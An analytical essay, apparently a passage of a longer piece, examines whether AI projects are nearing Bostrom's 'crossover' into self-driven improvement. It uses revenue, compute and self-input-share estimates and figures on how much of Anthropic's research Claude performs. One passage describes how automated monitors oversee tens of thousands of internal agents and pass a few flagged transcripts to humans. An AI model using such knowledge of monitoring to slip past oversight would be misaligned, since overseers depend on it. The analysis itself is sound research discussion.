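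It is harder to tell whether the boom has made AI progress faster. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, but training computation was already growing at about that rate before ChatGPT. This suggests that much of the new money has kept an old trend going as each step became more expensive. The trend itself is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for yearly growth between 2022 and 2024. The gains from work after training are more likely to be a true speed-up, because they come on top of the older trends. If that is right, money has helped, but no one has separated the effect of the extra spending from the effect of the new ideas that arrived at the same time.

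### How long would present growth have to last?

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2024, again in 2025, and probably again in 2026. No other AI company offers a better case for extrapolation. Its third-quarter revenue of 17 billion dollars amounts to 68 billion a year. To reach half of world output, about 63 trillion dollars, that revenue would have to grow about 930-fold. The table shows how long this would take if the rest of the world economy kept growing at 2.6% a year.

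The last column uses a more demanding target, that the company's value added equals the output of everyone else. It assumes that value added is 45% of revenue, the share that remained after computing costs in the first half of 2026.

| Growth in revenue | Revenue equals half of world output | Value added equals everyone else's output |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (2024 to 2026) | 3 years | 3.7 years |
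| 47% a quarter (third quarter of 2026) | 4.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% a year | 18 years | 22 years |

The growth rate matters much more than the choice between revenue and value added, and it has already dropped. Anthropic grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, while OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November. A few months of data are weak evidence about the next decade, but companies rarely keep up tenfold growth once they are large. Growing tenfold each year from 50 billion dollars in 2026 would also soon produce sums that are hard to believe: 500 billion in 2027, 5 trillion in 2028 and 50 trillion in 2029.

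That money would have to come from customers. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's total economic impact through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, and suggests that this is probably too low. On the tenfold path, Anthropic alone would collect more than twice that amount by the end of 2029. Firms might pay such sums if AI replaced a large part of their wage bill or let them produce far more, but not for slightly better office software.

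For now, computing power is a tighter limit than demand, since Anthropic says it cannot meet the demand it has. In the second quarter, its revenue was nearly 15 times higher than a year earlier, while its computing costs had only quadrupled, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The rest of the growth came from higher revenue per dollar of computing, which reached $2.08. That figure may rise further, but it can't triple every year for long, particularly if competitors cut their prices.

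If the ratio stays at 2.08, revenue of 5 trillion dollars in 2028 would require about 2.4 trillion dollars of spending on computing, more than double what the largest technology companies may invest in 2027. Electricity would also be a problem. Epoch AI cites forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. If its power use rose in line with revenue, it would need around 400 gigawatts in 2028, most of what the United States now uses on average. More efficient chips would reduce this, but hardly enough within two years.

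The accounts of the companies that pay for the equipment show fairly clearly the order in which the limits arrive.

The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts the four largest spenders' investment in fixed assets at 496.7 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, almost exactly the 498 billion in cash their businesses generated. If spending grows faster than that cash, the companies will have to use savings, borrow or bring in new shareholders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach 1.16 trillion dollars in 2027 and leave the companies about 163 billion short of cash.

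Capital therefore looks like the next limit after chips. If AI capital spending started at 1 trillion dollars a year and grew by 70% annually, the recent rate among the largest companies, it would pass 14 trillion after five years, or about a tenth of world output. Even that growth would not keep the leading laboratories' computing power quadrupling every year once they were using most of the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that spending would then have to more than double annually, which it considers feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

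Anthropic has already taken on some of the risk. By Mint's count, it has long-term commitments of 900.9 billion dollars, mostly for computing. Tully (2026) finds in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that, of seven contracts worth 630 billion dollars, the company cannot cancel 70% by value. If customers spend less than it hopes, it will still owe the money, and lenders will be slower to finance the next expansion.

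A defender of Bostrom could answer that a sufficiently capable AI would loosen all these limits by designing better chips, building power stations more cheaply and creating products that people would pay trillions for. It might, but the growth would then come from the AI's own abilities, and interest and money would only have helped the project reach that stage.

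## Where would the crossover lie?

Bostrom's argument needs either a crossover close to human level or explosive growth before it. How close the crossover is depends partly on how we define it. Grace's restatement of Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence 6* differs enough from the original that a project can pass the crossover on one version while falling far short on the other.

### Whose effort, and which inputs?

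Bostrom defines the crossover as the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. He adds in his mathematical box that the system's effort must dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement". So if hardware is a significant dimension, a system that writes all its own software hasn't reached the crossover while people still design the chips. Bostrom accepts in a note that there may be no sharp point, because the system may overtake outside researchers on one task after another.

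Grace restates the crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, so that better outputs give it better inputs. Bostrom counts only design effort, and he treats the project's staff as separate from the system they work on. Grace's version covers the whole project and everything it uses, including chips and electricity. One reader objected that an AI takes in most of its inputs from the outside world, since it has to learn about that world. The objection is fair if "inputs" means everything the system reads, but the definition counts only the inputs that improve the system.

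Staff are hard to classify in Grace's version. If researchers count as part of the project, any laboratory that does its own research already supplies most of its research labour, even without AI. The crossover marks something new only if human labour counts as an input bought from outside. The self-input share therefore treats wages like bills for chips and power.

It also excludes inputs that a project buys with its revenue. If these counted, every profitable firm would be past the crossover. For example, a profitable umbrella maker's sales pay for all its cloth, steel and wages, but its self-input share is close to zero. A better umbrella may bring in enough money to hire another designer, but it doesn't make the designers work any faster.

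AI companies can grow through sales too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which higher economic output pays for more computing power and data, which make the AI more capable. This may greatly speed up a project, but the project still relies on other firms to make what it buys, and those firms can sell to its rivals.

A country that trades with nobody makes everything it uses, so its self-input share is 100%. But if its engineers learn most of their new methods from foreign journals, foreigners do most of the work that improves its technology. The country is then well short of the crossover on Bostrom's definition. Its self-input share does not reflect the foreigners' contribution because the journals cost next to nothing. AI laboratories also use published research, so a share calculated from their accounts would make them look more independent than they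 are.

A project's own contribution is also hard to price, since nobody buys it. In the comments on Grace's next post, diegocaleiro gave the example of someone who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds a house only for himself, so the local economy, as measured by trade, doesn't grow. He compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade that outsiders never see.

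Whether a project has crossed over can depend on the price used to value its AI's research. Suppose a project spends 60 million dollars a year on human researchers and 40 million on chips, and its AI then takes over all the research. Valued at the researchers' old wages, the AI's work makes up 60% of the project's inputs. But if AI research becomes so plentiful that the same work sells for a tenth of that price, the work is worth 6 million and the self-input share falls to 13%. The share is therefore a poor guide to how much of the research the AI does, though it is a reasonable guide to how much the project still depends on others.

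Even if we set prices aside, it may be impossible to divide the credit. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* compared the problem to a child who gets faster at counting pennies through practice, and then faster still when somebody shows her how to count them in groups of five. Both improvements appear as faster counting. In a laboratory they would be mixed, and each may be useless without the other. If research would fall by 60% without the AI and by 90% without the people, neither figure is the AI's share of the credit, since the two add up to 150%.

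For a claim about one project, we also have to draw the system's boundary around that project. Bostrom suggests that if one AI improves a second, which in turn improves the first, we can treat them as parts of one larger system. This is sensible for two programs in one laboratory, but if we keep adding everyone who contributes, the system becomes the world economy, which has always supplied all its own inputs.

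### How much does a better product help its own maker?

Grace illustrates the crossover with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, a radical improvement to a product that its own staff use. If they spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working time, the improvement saves them 0.05% of that working time. Google's next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last one.

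Repeating the improvement wouldn't help much. Even if every search were instant, the staff would save only 0.5% of their time and work about 1.005 times as fast.

Grace then imagines that Google's services also organise its employees' meals and thoughts, drive their cars and so on. If Google made all of these services 10% more efficient at once, its employees might become close to 10% more productive, and Grace says Google would then have reached the crossover. She thinks this scenario is perhaps easier to imagine for Google than for other projects, but still fairly hard.

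It isn't obvious that Google would have reached the crossover by her own definition. Google would still pay human researchers and buy its computers from other firms, so most of its inputs by value could come from outside. Her example instead shows the feedback getting stronger. A 10% better product makes the work 0.05% more effective in the first case and almost 10% more effective in the second.

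People have long used tools to make better tools. Grace mentions that Hanson asked why the explosion argument doesn't apply to such tools, and pointed to the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools. The search example suggests part of an answer. Most tools help with only a small part of their makers' work, whereas an AI that can do research might help with nearly all of it.

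*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) bases its threshold on the strength of the feedback. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, a gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the gains shrink from cycle to cycle. The paper argues that self-amplifying improvement begins when the number passes 1, however intelligent the system is.

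The crossover, where each improvement starts to produce a larger one, need not come when the AI supplies half of the research effort. Suppose an AI supplies 20% of the effort and people supply the rest. If the AI becomes 10% better at research, total effort rises by 2%. For the gains to grow, that extra 2% must produce a further improvement of more than 10% in the AI. If the AI supplies half of the effort, an extra 5% must do so, and if it supplies all of it, an extra 10%. The requirement gets steadily easier to meet as the AI's share rises, with no sudden change at one half.

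A project could therefore have a reproduction number above 1 while people still do most of the work, if improvements come easily enough. It could also be past Bostrom's crossover with a reproduction number below 1, like the island workshop. The reproduction number is the better threshold for predicting an explosion, but it is harder to measure. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, evaluations increasingly measure parts of the feedback loop but don't yet show how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later AI development.

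It still matters whether a project produces most of its own improvement. If most of it comes from outsiders, the project has to keep them willing to help, and it can hardly outpace them while it needs them.

### Two projects that start out alike

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace compares two projects in a simple model. Both start at a tenth of the world's size and initially grow at the same pace. One supplies all its own inputs, so it is at the crossover from the start. The other relies on the world for most of its improvement and doesn't reach the crossover until it is as large as the world. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly.

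The following equations are an illustration that behaves in this way, and are not Grace's own. Let x be the size of a project as a fraction of the world's size, and x′ its growth per year:

self-sufficient project: x′ = a·x²

helped project: x′ = b·x·(1 + x)

The effort behind the first project is x, and the effort behind the second is 1 + x because the world contributes 1. In both cases, recalcitrance falls as the project grows, as in Bostrom's worked example.

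At the start, x is 0.1, so the first project has 0.1 units of effort behind it and the second has 1.1, eleven times as much. For both to grow at the same initial rate, b must equal a/11. If a is 1, each initially grows 10% a year.

In the last column of the table, b equals a, so the helped project gets as much improvement from each unit of effort as the self-sufficient project. The helped project initially grows 110% a year.

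| Size of the project | Self-sufficient | Helped, same initial growth | Helped, same return on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice its initial size | 5 years | 6.7 years | 0.6 years |
| As large as the world | 9 years | 18.8 years | 1.7 years |
| Ten times the world | 9.9 years | 25.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Infinite | 10 years | 26.4 years | 2.4 years |

With the same initial growth, the helped project takes more than twice as long to match the world, which Grace notes may seem counterintuitive. The last column shows that the help itself does not slow the project. The helped project in her comparison is slower because it needs eleven times as much effort to grow at the same pace. Most of that effort comes from a world that stays the same size, so doubling the project adds little to the total effort, whereas doubling the self-sufficient project doubles the effort behind it.

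Two laboratories could therefore be equally large and growing equally fast, even though one was about to take off and the other had decades to go. To tell them apart, observers would have to know how much of its growth each laboratory was producing itself. In the illustration, the helped project supplies 9% of the effort at the start and 50% when it matches the world.

We shouldn't take the dates when projects reach infinite size literally because, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, real development happens in rounds that take time. The two projects could still differ in this way even if neither became infinite.

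The more doubtful assumption is that the whole world helps, when most of it is working on other things. If the world devotes only a fraction f of its capacity to the project, the equation becomes

x′ = b·x·(f + x)

and the crossover is at x = f. With f at 1%, a project a tenth the size of the world would have passed it long ago. Capital spending on AI is approaching 1% of world output, and all the AI companies share the results. By this rough measure, f for any one of them is well below 1%. A project could therefore cross over while it was still a very small part of the world economy.

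### What if the rest of the world improves too?

Grace's model holds the world at a fixed size. But in a comment on her next post, she pointed out that most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace.

The inference is good if outsiders can also use what they supply to the project. A firm that sells the project a better chip can usually sell the same chip to others, and anyone can read a published algorithm. The inference is weaker if a project has exclusive contracts, or combines common ingredients in a way nobody else has thought of. A government might also pay thousands of outside researchers to work in secret for one project. So some projects could gain on the world before crossover, but they would need an advantage that others couldn't buy.

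A comment in *Superintelligence 6* points out that, for any one AI project, the rest of the world includes rival AI projects that may be growing just as quickly. If AI also improves every part of the economy that relies on labour, growth outside the project should rise further. The commenter asks whether we should expect a project to reach the crossover at all.

We can quantify this by assuming that the world grows at some fraction of the project's growth rate. Suppose again that the project starts at a tenth of the world's size and that the whole world helps it. To cross over, the project has to close a tenfold gap while the world is also growing.

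| World's growth rate, compared with the project's | Growth the project needs | World's growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10-fold | None |
| One quarter | 22-fold | 2.2-fold |
| One half | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| Three quarters | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Nine tenths | 10 billion-fold | 1 billion-fold |
| Equal | Never crosses over | No limit |

If the rest of the world grows half as fast as the project, the project must grow a hundredfold instead of tenfold to reach the crossover. If it grows nine tenths as fast, the required growth is so large that physical limits would probably prevent it. If the two grow equally fast, both might grow explosively, but the project would still supply only 9% of the effort behind its own improvement.

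When the rest of the world is growing, the project has to grow more to reach the crossover, but it can still reach it sooner because the world's growing help speeds it up. In the illustration with falling recalcitrance, if the world grows half as fast as the project, the crossover comes after about 16 years instead of 18.8, even though the project has to grow ten times as much to get there.

The result is very different if recalcitrance stays constant, so that each unit of effort always yields the same improvement. A project that again starts by growing 10% a year would need about 66 years to match a world that did not grow. If the world grows by 2.6% a year, the rate the IMF projects for 2026, the project never reaches the crossover, and the share of the effort it supplies levels off at about 35%. Under this assumption, steady world growth above roughly 1.8% a year prevents the crossover.

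These numbers depend on invented starting values, but they suggest that continued growth may not be enough for a project to reach the crossover, because the crossover can move as outside effort grows. The project has to grow faster than the outside effort that goes into it for long enough to close the gap.

### Research labour and everything else

So far we have treated the crossover as a single point, but a project may take over the research long before it can make its own chips. If its AI does all the research and other companies supply the rest, it has crossed over in research labour. Whether it has crossed over in Bostrom's sense depends on how strictly we read his phrase about all significant dimensions, because chip designers at other companies may still produce much of the improvement.

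*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why a crossover in research labour might be enough to speed up progress. In its basic model, people and AI systems improve the efficiency of algorithms, and better algorithms combine with training computation to make AI more capable. Acceleration is self-sustaining, in the paper's terms, when AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. These inputs can be very large as long as they don't have to grow, so a project could buy all its chips and still meet this condition.

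An AI could also do all its own research and still fail the condition. The same paper allows for bottlenecks, where progress stalls because people, computing power or data remain necessary. The loop also works only if more efficient algorithms improve the abilities an AI needs to find still better algorithms. If they mostly made it better at something else, such as drawing pictures, the research wouldn't speed up much.

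A crossover in all inputs is much harder to reach. One participant in *Superintelligence 6* argued that a system able to manufacture components like the ones it runs on would need the skills of dozens of kinds of specialist, and would already be superintelligent. That may be too strong, since a project could own factories and still employ people in them. But the participant was right that takeoff will be slow or moderate if an AI needs more hardware for each round of improvement and people have to help make it.

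A project that supplied all its own hardware would still be far from dominating world production. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about 50 billion dollars, or 0.04% of world output. If the company could make computing of that value entirely for itself, from the raw materials up, it would be largely self-sufficient, but that production would have to grow more than 1,200-fold to equal half of world output. In practice OpenAI would need to produce more than 50 billion dollars' worth, because a modern chip industry spreads its costs over many customers and doesn't shrink easily to serve one. But even the whole industry's capital spending is far below half of world output.

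A crossover in research labour would therefore support claim (a), that the project drives its own improvement, but only for its software. A crossover in all inputs would support the claim without that restriction.

Neither would establish claim (b), that the project innovates faster than everyone else together. A project whose AI does all its research might have an enormous research staff, which would make (b) more plausible, but its rivals might have reached the crossover in the same month and have staffs just as large.

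A crossover in research labour is weak evidence for claim (c), that the project produces most of the world's output, because research is a small part of that output. A crossover in all inputs is somewhat better evidence, since it would show that the project could run mines, factories and power stations in addition to laboratories. But the project would still have to do this on a vastly larger scale for claim (c) to hold.

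## How much of their own inputs do AI projects produce now?

A project can reach the crossover in research labour and still buy all its chips, so we have to measure each input separately. Anthropic offers unusually detailed figures for this. It reports how much of its coding and research Claude does, it let outsiders inspect its records in autumn 2026, and in its prospectus it names the companies that supply its computing power.

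### How much of the research does AI do?

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs by itself. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines that went into production.

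Outsiders have doubted such claims before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this had not happened even at Anthropic. Companies also measure AI's share of their code differently. In October 2024 Google reported that more than a quarter of its new code was generated by AI and then reviewed and accepted by engineers, which is not quite Anthropic's measure.

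Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated the automation of each from 0 to 5. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

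Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so about two thirds was at level 3, where people still closely direct the work. None was at level 5, where an AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. An AI may overrate work done by AI, and some work leaves more written records than other work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements.

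In August, about 30,000 agents, or copies of the model working on tasks, were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People can't watch that many, so software does most of the monitoring while the agents work, and the researchers who set the tasks supervise the results. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

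Claude is weakest at deciding what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

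Claude can do much more when given a well-chosen problem. In April 2026 Anthropic had a team of agents research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak model's performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

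In September 2026, OpenAI also claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

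We can't rank the companies by these reports because one measures lines of code, another measures how much supervision a task needs, and a third measures the length of tasks. Each company also evaluates itself, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published its index.

### Why a large share of the work may save little time

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and needs no time at all to do it. The rest still takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 1 − s of its original time, and the speed-up can be at most

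1/(1 − s)

For the 26% of the work that Claude leads, this limit is a speedup of about 1.35 times. An AI that did half of the work could at most double the speed, and one that did 90% could make the work at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

In the formula, s is a share of working time. If engineers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and Claude now writes 80% of that code instantly, s is 24% and the speed-up is at most 1.32-fold. Using the 80% figure for s would give a fivefold speed-up, which is far too high.

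The same limit applies to large gains on a single step. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But if such a program takes 5% of a project's time, running it 52 times as fast makes the project only about 5% faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with.

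Anthropic has already found some bottlenecks in its work. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and the staff have more ideas than they can pursue. An automated reviewer now also reads proposed changes. Anthropic calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, so it helps the human reviewers but doesn't replace them.

Some of Claude's work saves no time because nobody would otherwise have done it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable, but they did not advance its research by four years.

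But the limit of 1.35 may also be too low, because it ignores Claude's help with the other 74% of the work. If that work went about 1.5 times as fast and the 26% took no time, Anthropic would work twice as fast overall. The index doesn't show how much time people save at level 3, so we need separate evidence on speed.

### How much faster is the work going?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

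These answers are probably too high. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess, with low confidence, that staff were effectively working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

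People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had saved them time. That result is old for such a fast-changing technology. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a larger trial, begun later, with around 40 developers. This trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest users of AI too. This was mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR (2026) therefore considers its estimate of AI's benefit a likely lower bound.

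Programmers' speed matters here only because it affects how fast the AI improves. The best evidence on that rate of improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to Anthropic's staff, data on its computing power, and test results for its unreleased models. METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

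Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people, but considers that figure very uncertain.

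The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. The unreleased models make it hard to describe the record as a single jump at Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after it, though Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit that description. He adds that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model six weeks earlier.

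Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

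We can use METR's numbers to roughly estimate how much progress Anthropic would lose without AI. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then 0.8 of the current 2, or 40%, depends on AI. Across METR's range for the pace, this share varies from 18% to 53%. These figures exclude any help AI was already providing before October 2025.

The share is higher for software alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the yearly growth of AI's effective computing power into factors of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from greater spending and 3 from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, algorithms provide about 45% of the growth. If Anthropic's progress had the same make-up before its pace doubled, and its computing power has kept growing at the old rate, all of the extra progress must come from software,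 which would now be improving about three times as fast. AI would account for about 55% of that software progress, or between a third and two thirds using METR's range for the pace.

By this count, Anthropic could be close to the crossover in research labour. But if Anthropic removed the people instead of the AI, it would lose nearly all of its software progress, because Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area the company measured. The 55% is therefore not AI's share of the credit. A stricter test would measure how much Claude could achieve if nobody chose its problems or checked its results, which still seems to be rather little at the end of 2026.

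### Who makes the computers and the electricity?

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses, so its contracts show who supplies its computing power. Tom's Hardware lists the contracts for future supply that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Value, billions of dollars | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About 161 | Five-year leases |
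| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | 125–150 (estimated) | Delivery 2028–2031 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | At least 114.5 | To 2033 |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, partly on Amazon's own chips | At least 110 | To 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least 44.9 | To 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About 41.3 | Into 2034 |
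| AMD | AMD chips | More than 20 | From 2027 |

These amounts add up to roughly 800 billion dollars, but some are minimum payments and others are upper limits, so the actual total could be higher or lower. For example, Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

The chip suppliers also rely on other companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips but don't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can provide.

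Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This will reduce the rent it pays but not its need for chips. It has also promised to cover the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centres and to bring new power generation online, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK). Anthropic would then pay for more of the infrastructure, but other firms would still build nearly all of it.

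AI has begun to improve some of this hardware and the way companies use it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes many variants of a program, tests them and develops the best ones further. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made an important operation in the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, another example of Amdahl's law. Genewein and colleagues mention that AlphaEvolve has also improved circuits in production chips.

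For every 100 billion dollars' worth of computers, a 0.7% gain is like getting another 700 million dollars' worth for almost nothing. That would be valuable to Google, but it still had to buy or build the original 100 billion dollars' worth.

Claude might also contribute through Anthropic's suppliers. If an engineer at Broadcom uses Claude to design part of a chip that Anthropic later leases, some of what Anthropic pays for is its own output. The effect is probably small for now. If Claude made up 1% of a supplier's costs, about 1% of Anthropic's payments to that supplier would be for Claude's work.

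AI can make training data more easily than it can make chips. Genewein and colleagues think AI is plausibly already creating better data for the next generation of models, for example when a model reasons at length about a problem and its developers train a successor on the results. The value of this data is hard to estimate because laboratories mostly keep it private.

### What share of its inputs does a laboratory supply?

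Estimating Anthropic's self-input share for the first half of 2026 from these figures requires some guesses. We assume that half of its roughly 5,000 employees worked on research and engineering, and that each cost 800,000 dollars a year in pay and shares. Human research labour then cost 1 billion dollars over the six months. Computing for research and internal use cost 5.9 billion dollars. The estimate ignores data, offices and other small items.

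The result also depends on how we price Claude's research. We could value it at the wages of the additional people Anthropic would have needed to do the same work. If AI doubles what each person produces, its work is worth another $1 billion, and the self-input share is 1 divided by 7.9, or 13%. The table applies this method to several estimates of the productivity gain.

| Productivity with AI, compared with none | AI's share of research labour | Self-input share |
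|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 35% | 7% |
| 2 times | 50% | 13% |
| 4 times (staff poll, March 2026) | 75% | 30% |
| 12 times (staff reports, October 2026) | 92% | 61% |

In the row for doubled productivity, AI supplies half of the research labour but only about an eighth of all inputs, because computing costs almost six times as much as the researchers. If each researcher cost twice as much as assumed, the self-input share in that row would be 20%.

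The method fails for the last row, which seems to show a crossover in all inputs. It values Claude's work over six months at 11 billion dollars, as if Anthropic would otherwise have hired 27,500 more researchers at full pay. Anthropic could hardly have found that many, and the last thousand would have added much less than the first.

Claude's labour is also far cheaper than human labour. In the experiment on supervising a stronger model, the agents used about $22.50 of computing an hour, while a person paid $800,000 a year costs about $400 an hour. If an hour of an agent's work replaces an hour of a person's and is valued at its running cost, the self-input share in the row for doubled productivity falls from 13% to less than 1%. Even this money goes to the companies that own the computers, and the computing bill already includes it.

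A best guess might be that AI projects produce around 10% of their own inputs as of mid-2026, though the estimate could range from almost zero to about 30% depending on the price used. Google's share may be somewhat higher because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. But it depends on outside factories to make its chips, and on human engineers to design most of them.

For Anthropic's AI to supply half of all inputs, its research would have to be worth as much as everything the company buys for research. In the first half of 2026 that would have meant 6.9 billion dollars, or about seven times the assumed cost of its human researchers. Anthropic's spending on computing is set to rise steeply, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will average 103 billion dollars a year once the suppliers deliver. If two thirds of that computing goes to research,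 about the same share as in the first half of 2026, Claude's work would have to be worth about 35 times what the researchers cost now. A laboratory can therefore automate more of its research while its AI gets further from supplying half of all inputs, as long as spending on computing grows faster than the value of the AI's work.

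## Would progress speed up once a project drives its own improvement?

A project could hand all its research to its own AI and still improve more slowly every year. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher but also uses up one of the easier improvements, and the second effect may outweigh the first. Economists describe this with a standard equation they developed to explain why steady technical progress tends to need more and more researchers.

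### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, a laboratory that doubles its effort speeds up by only 52%, because people who work side by side duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size slows down by 29% each time the software doubles in efficiency.

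If AI does all the research using a fixed stock of computers, doubling software efficiency, A, doubles research effort, E. The growth rate of A then varies as A^(λ−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 0.93 times as long as the last when λ is 0.6, and about 1.07 times as long when λ is 0.4.

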